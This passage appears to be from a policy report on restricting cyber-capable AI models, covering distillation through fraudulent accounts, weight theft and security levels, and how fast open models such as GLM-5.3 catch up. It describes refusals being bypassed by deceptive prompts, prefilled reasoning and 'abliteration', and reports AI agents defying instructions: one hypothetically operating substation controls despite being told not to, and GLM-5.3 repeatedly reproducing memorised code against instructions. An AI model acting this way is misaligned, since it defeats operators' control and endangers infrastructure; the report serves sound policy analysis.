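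The federal powers over catastrophic risk would be more useful in March, because officials would then judge what an attack might do. If dozens of distributors used the same controller, officials could reasonably predict that a single attack would cause more than $1 billion in damage. But they would first have to learn of the test result. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would not clearly help, because finding a dangerous ability is not a critical safety incident. Officials might learn of the result from the Act's regular risk reports or an outside assessor, perhaps months later.

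The outcome changes if there are no criminals and the distributor's own agent operates the substation controls despite an instruction not to. Even if an engineer stops it before the power fails, the Kill Switch Act could allow Homeland Security to order the developer to disable the agent's ability to operate those controls. Other distributors might be using the same agent to dispatch repair crews, and shutting it down completely during a storm could leave those crews without instructions.

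## Copied models, open weights and how long restrictions last

Access programmes and security laws work best while only a few developers have models with a dangerous ability. A competitor can train a model on a restricted model's answers, a thief can copy the weights, or another developer can build a comparable model and publish it. In each case, the developer that restricted the original model cannot monitor who uses the copy or rival model, or switch that model off.

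### Copying through false accounts

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a stronger model through ordinary customer accounts. It might have the stronger model solve thousands of programming tasks, then train its own model to imitate the solutions. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts.

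Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, programming and tool use.

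The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. As with GTG-1002, individual requests looked harmless, so Anthropic had to search for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts and shared payment methods. It has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the most common ways of setting up false accounts.

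Anthropic expressed "high confidence" about who was responsible. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These claims are fairly specific, but they come from a competitor that also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. The announcement contains no account records that an outsider could check, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the copied models.

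The independent evidence is indirect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks. Copying could explain this, because Fable's classifiers block advanced attack requests, leaving few such answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cybersecurity. It also had little time to copy Fable, which was available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July.

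If The Decoder's explanation is right, classifiers also make dangerous abilities harder to copy. Distillation would then spread general programming skill much faster than the ability to build exploits.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's capabilities, including those the classifiers block. In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, each matched to a kind of attacker. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop most attacks by that kind of attacker.

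| Level | Attackers | Approximate upper limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their normal operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

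RAND did not think any company could reach level 5 at the time, and expected it would require help from national security agencies. Companies' public goals in 2025 were well below level 5. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended roughly level 2 for models that reached its thresholds for dangerous cyber ability. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 to stop most attackers, but did not claim to stop sophisticated state operations. The EU and some American states have since made weight security a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice requires every developer to consider attacks by insiders and non-state outsiders, which corresponds roughly to level 3.

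One of Anthropic's measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights are one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

A spy agency that stole a model would have no reason to publish it. The time until a comparable open model appears can therefore overestimate how long a restriction keeps the ability from a hostile state.

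### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay before open release is easier to measure because anyone can test a published model. Estimates differ according to the test:

| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute | General ability of the best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 in simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

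Epoch's previous average was three months, so the gap in general ability had not narrowed. The gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4 to 7 months for the two Chinese models AISI tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the simulated company network, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best cyber model of its time. The 4-to-7-month range therefore describes the best open model better than open models in general.

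The American testing centre CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In overall ability, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model that was six months old. The delay therefore varies by ability, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

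### Whether an open equivalent of Mythos Preview has appeared

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models follow 4 to 7 months behind, an equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November. AISI did not make this prediction, and it cautioned that its results could not show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. The dates can still be used as a simple check on how long a restriction lasts.

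Some of the April findings did not require a restricted model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model. However, AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which a model searching a whole operating system has to find itself.

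Turning a flaw into a working attack is a better test than finding one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep, who said of building exploits, "Nothing open-weight is close to that," although the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had just beaten Claude Code at detecting a common type of flaw.

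Kimi K3 came somewhat closer later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" and finished once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April and finished three times. Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never used any of them to run its own code, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading American models did so with an average of 20. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

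The best candidate is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai said it would release the weights two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance. On a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

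An open model therefore matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within the predicted window. There are two reasons not to assume that open models also matched everything else it could do.

The ExploitBench flaws are public, so a model may have seen them or their fixes in training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a different test, in which the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so memory may have helped Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Memory is a less likely explanation for another of Anthropic's results, in which GLM-5.3, working with human researchers, found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could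 read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 may also be weaker at other parts of an attack. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical. The article also reports NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. That would put it at about the level of Mythos Preview. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's broader cyber index and places GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, a full equivalent of Mythos Preview would be due between early October and early November.

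Few safeguards remain once such a model is public. Anthropic got around GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% of attempts with a deceptive prompt and in 92% by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it. It also used "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals. The altered model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Running the full model takes a lot of computing power, but attackers can rent that, or may need only a smaller version. One such version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing.

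### China's restrictions on its own models

Z.ai imposed the two-week delay itself, as a restriction on access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. In *GLM-5.3*, the description published with the weights, Z.ai says cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

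*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two-week delay was less than a sixth of the usual 90-day period for repairing a flaw. It could have helped Z.ai's partners prepare, but most other organisations would have had little time to install any resulting fixes. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them, while Moonshot chose a custom licence for Kimi K3. A licence gives a company grounds to sue a business that breaks its terms, but it would hardly deter a criminal who had downloaded the model.

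The Chinese government may go further. In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) wrote in July that the United States and China were both tightening control over frontier models. China has its own reasons to do so, because a criminal can use an open Chinese model against a Chinese bank as easily as against an American one. If China stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, restrictions on American models would probably last longer. The United States cannot stop those companies from publishing through its own access rules, because Executive Order 14409 relies on developers volunteering and Z.ai has no obvious reason to volunteer.

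### A head start for defenders or protection for incumbents

People who accept that restrictions are temporary still disagree about whether they are worthwhile. Anthropic argues that a few months' delay lets defenders repair the most important systems first. If that is right, Glasswing's partners should have fixed most of their dangerous flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, and attacks with open models should succeed mainly against other organisations. By the same reasoning, developers should relax each restriction once the same ability is freely available.

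The results so far are mixed. The original partners had almost five months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, while those who joined in June had less than three. Organisations that applied to Anthropic's expanded programme in October had no head start over users of GLM-5.3. The low patch count suggests that software makers and their customers repaired too little to make full use of the earlier partners' head start. Anthropic relaxed its rules after GLM-5.3 appeared, opening its programme to more applicants and blocking fewer requests. That is consistent with its argument, though commercial pressure could have had the same effect.

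Critics argue that the restrictions burden honest users while protecting the business of established AI companies. If they are right, attackers will switch to open models, and the restrictions will prevent few attacks. Developers will also keep their restrictions after comparable models become free, and will lobby against those models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese rivals were undercutting their prices. The article also cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about Chinese open models.

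The price difference gives the companies a clear commercial motive. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. On the tasks shared by DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50. But von Thun and Loke both accept that the companies' safety concerns are genuine, and government testers have also found that Chinese open models can carry out attacks. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the rules, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

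The critics have a stronger case when the measures target open models that are already public. If the United States banned GLM-5.3, law-abiding users such as hospitals would delete their copies, but criminals would keep theirs. Defenders would also lose a useful tool. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder.

Restrictions on newer closed models are easier to defend because those models can still do more than GLM-5.3. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, an open equivalent would appear between early January and early April 2027. Developers could review their restrictions task by task. Once an open model builds a type of exploit as reliably as a restricted one, there is little reason to make a penetration tester wait two weeks for permission to use the restricted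 model for that task.

The hypothetical water utility can already run GLM-5.3 on its own or rented servers and search its network for flaws without applying to anyone, but it would have to supervise the model itself. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway. The utility should therefore start by running the model on a copy of its network and keep it away from the computers that control chlorine dosing.
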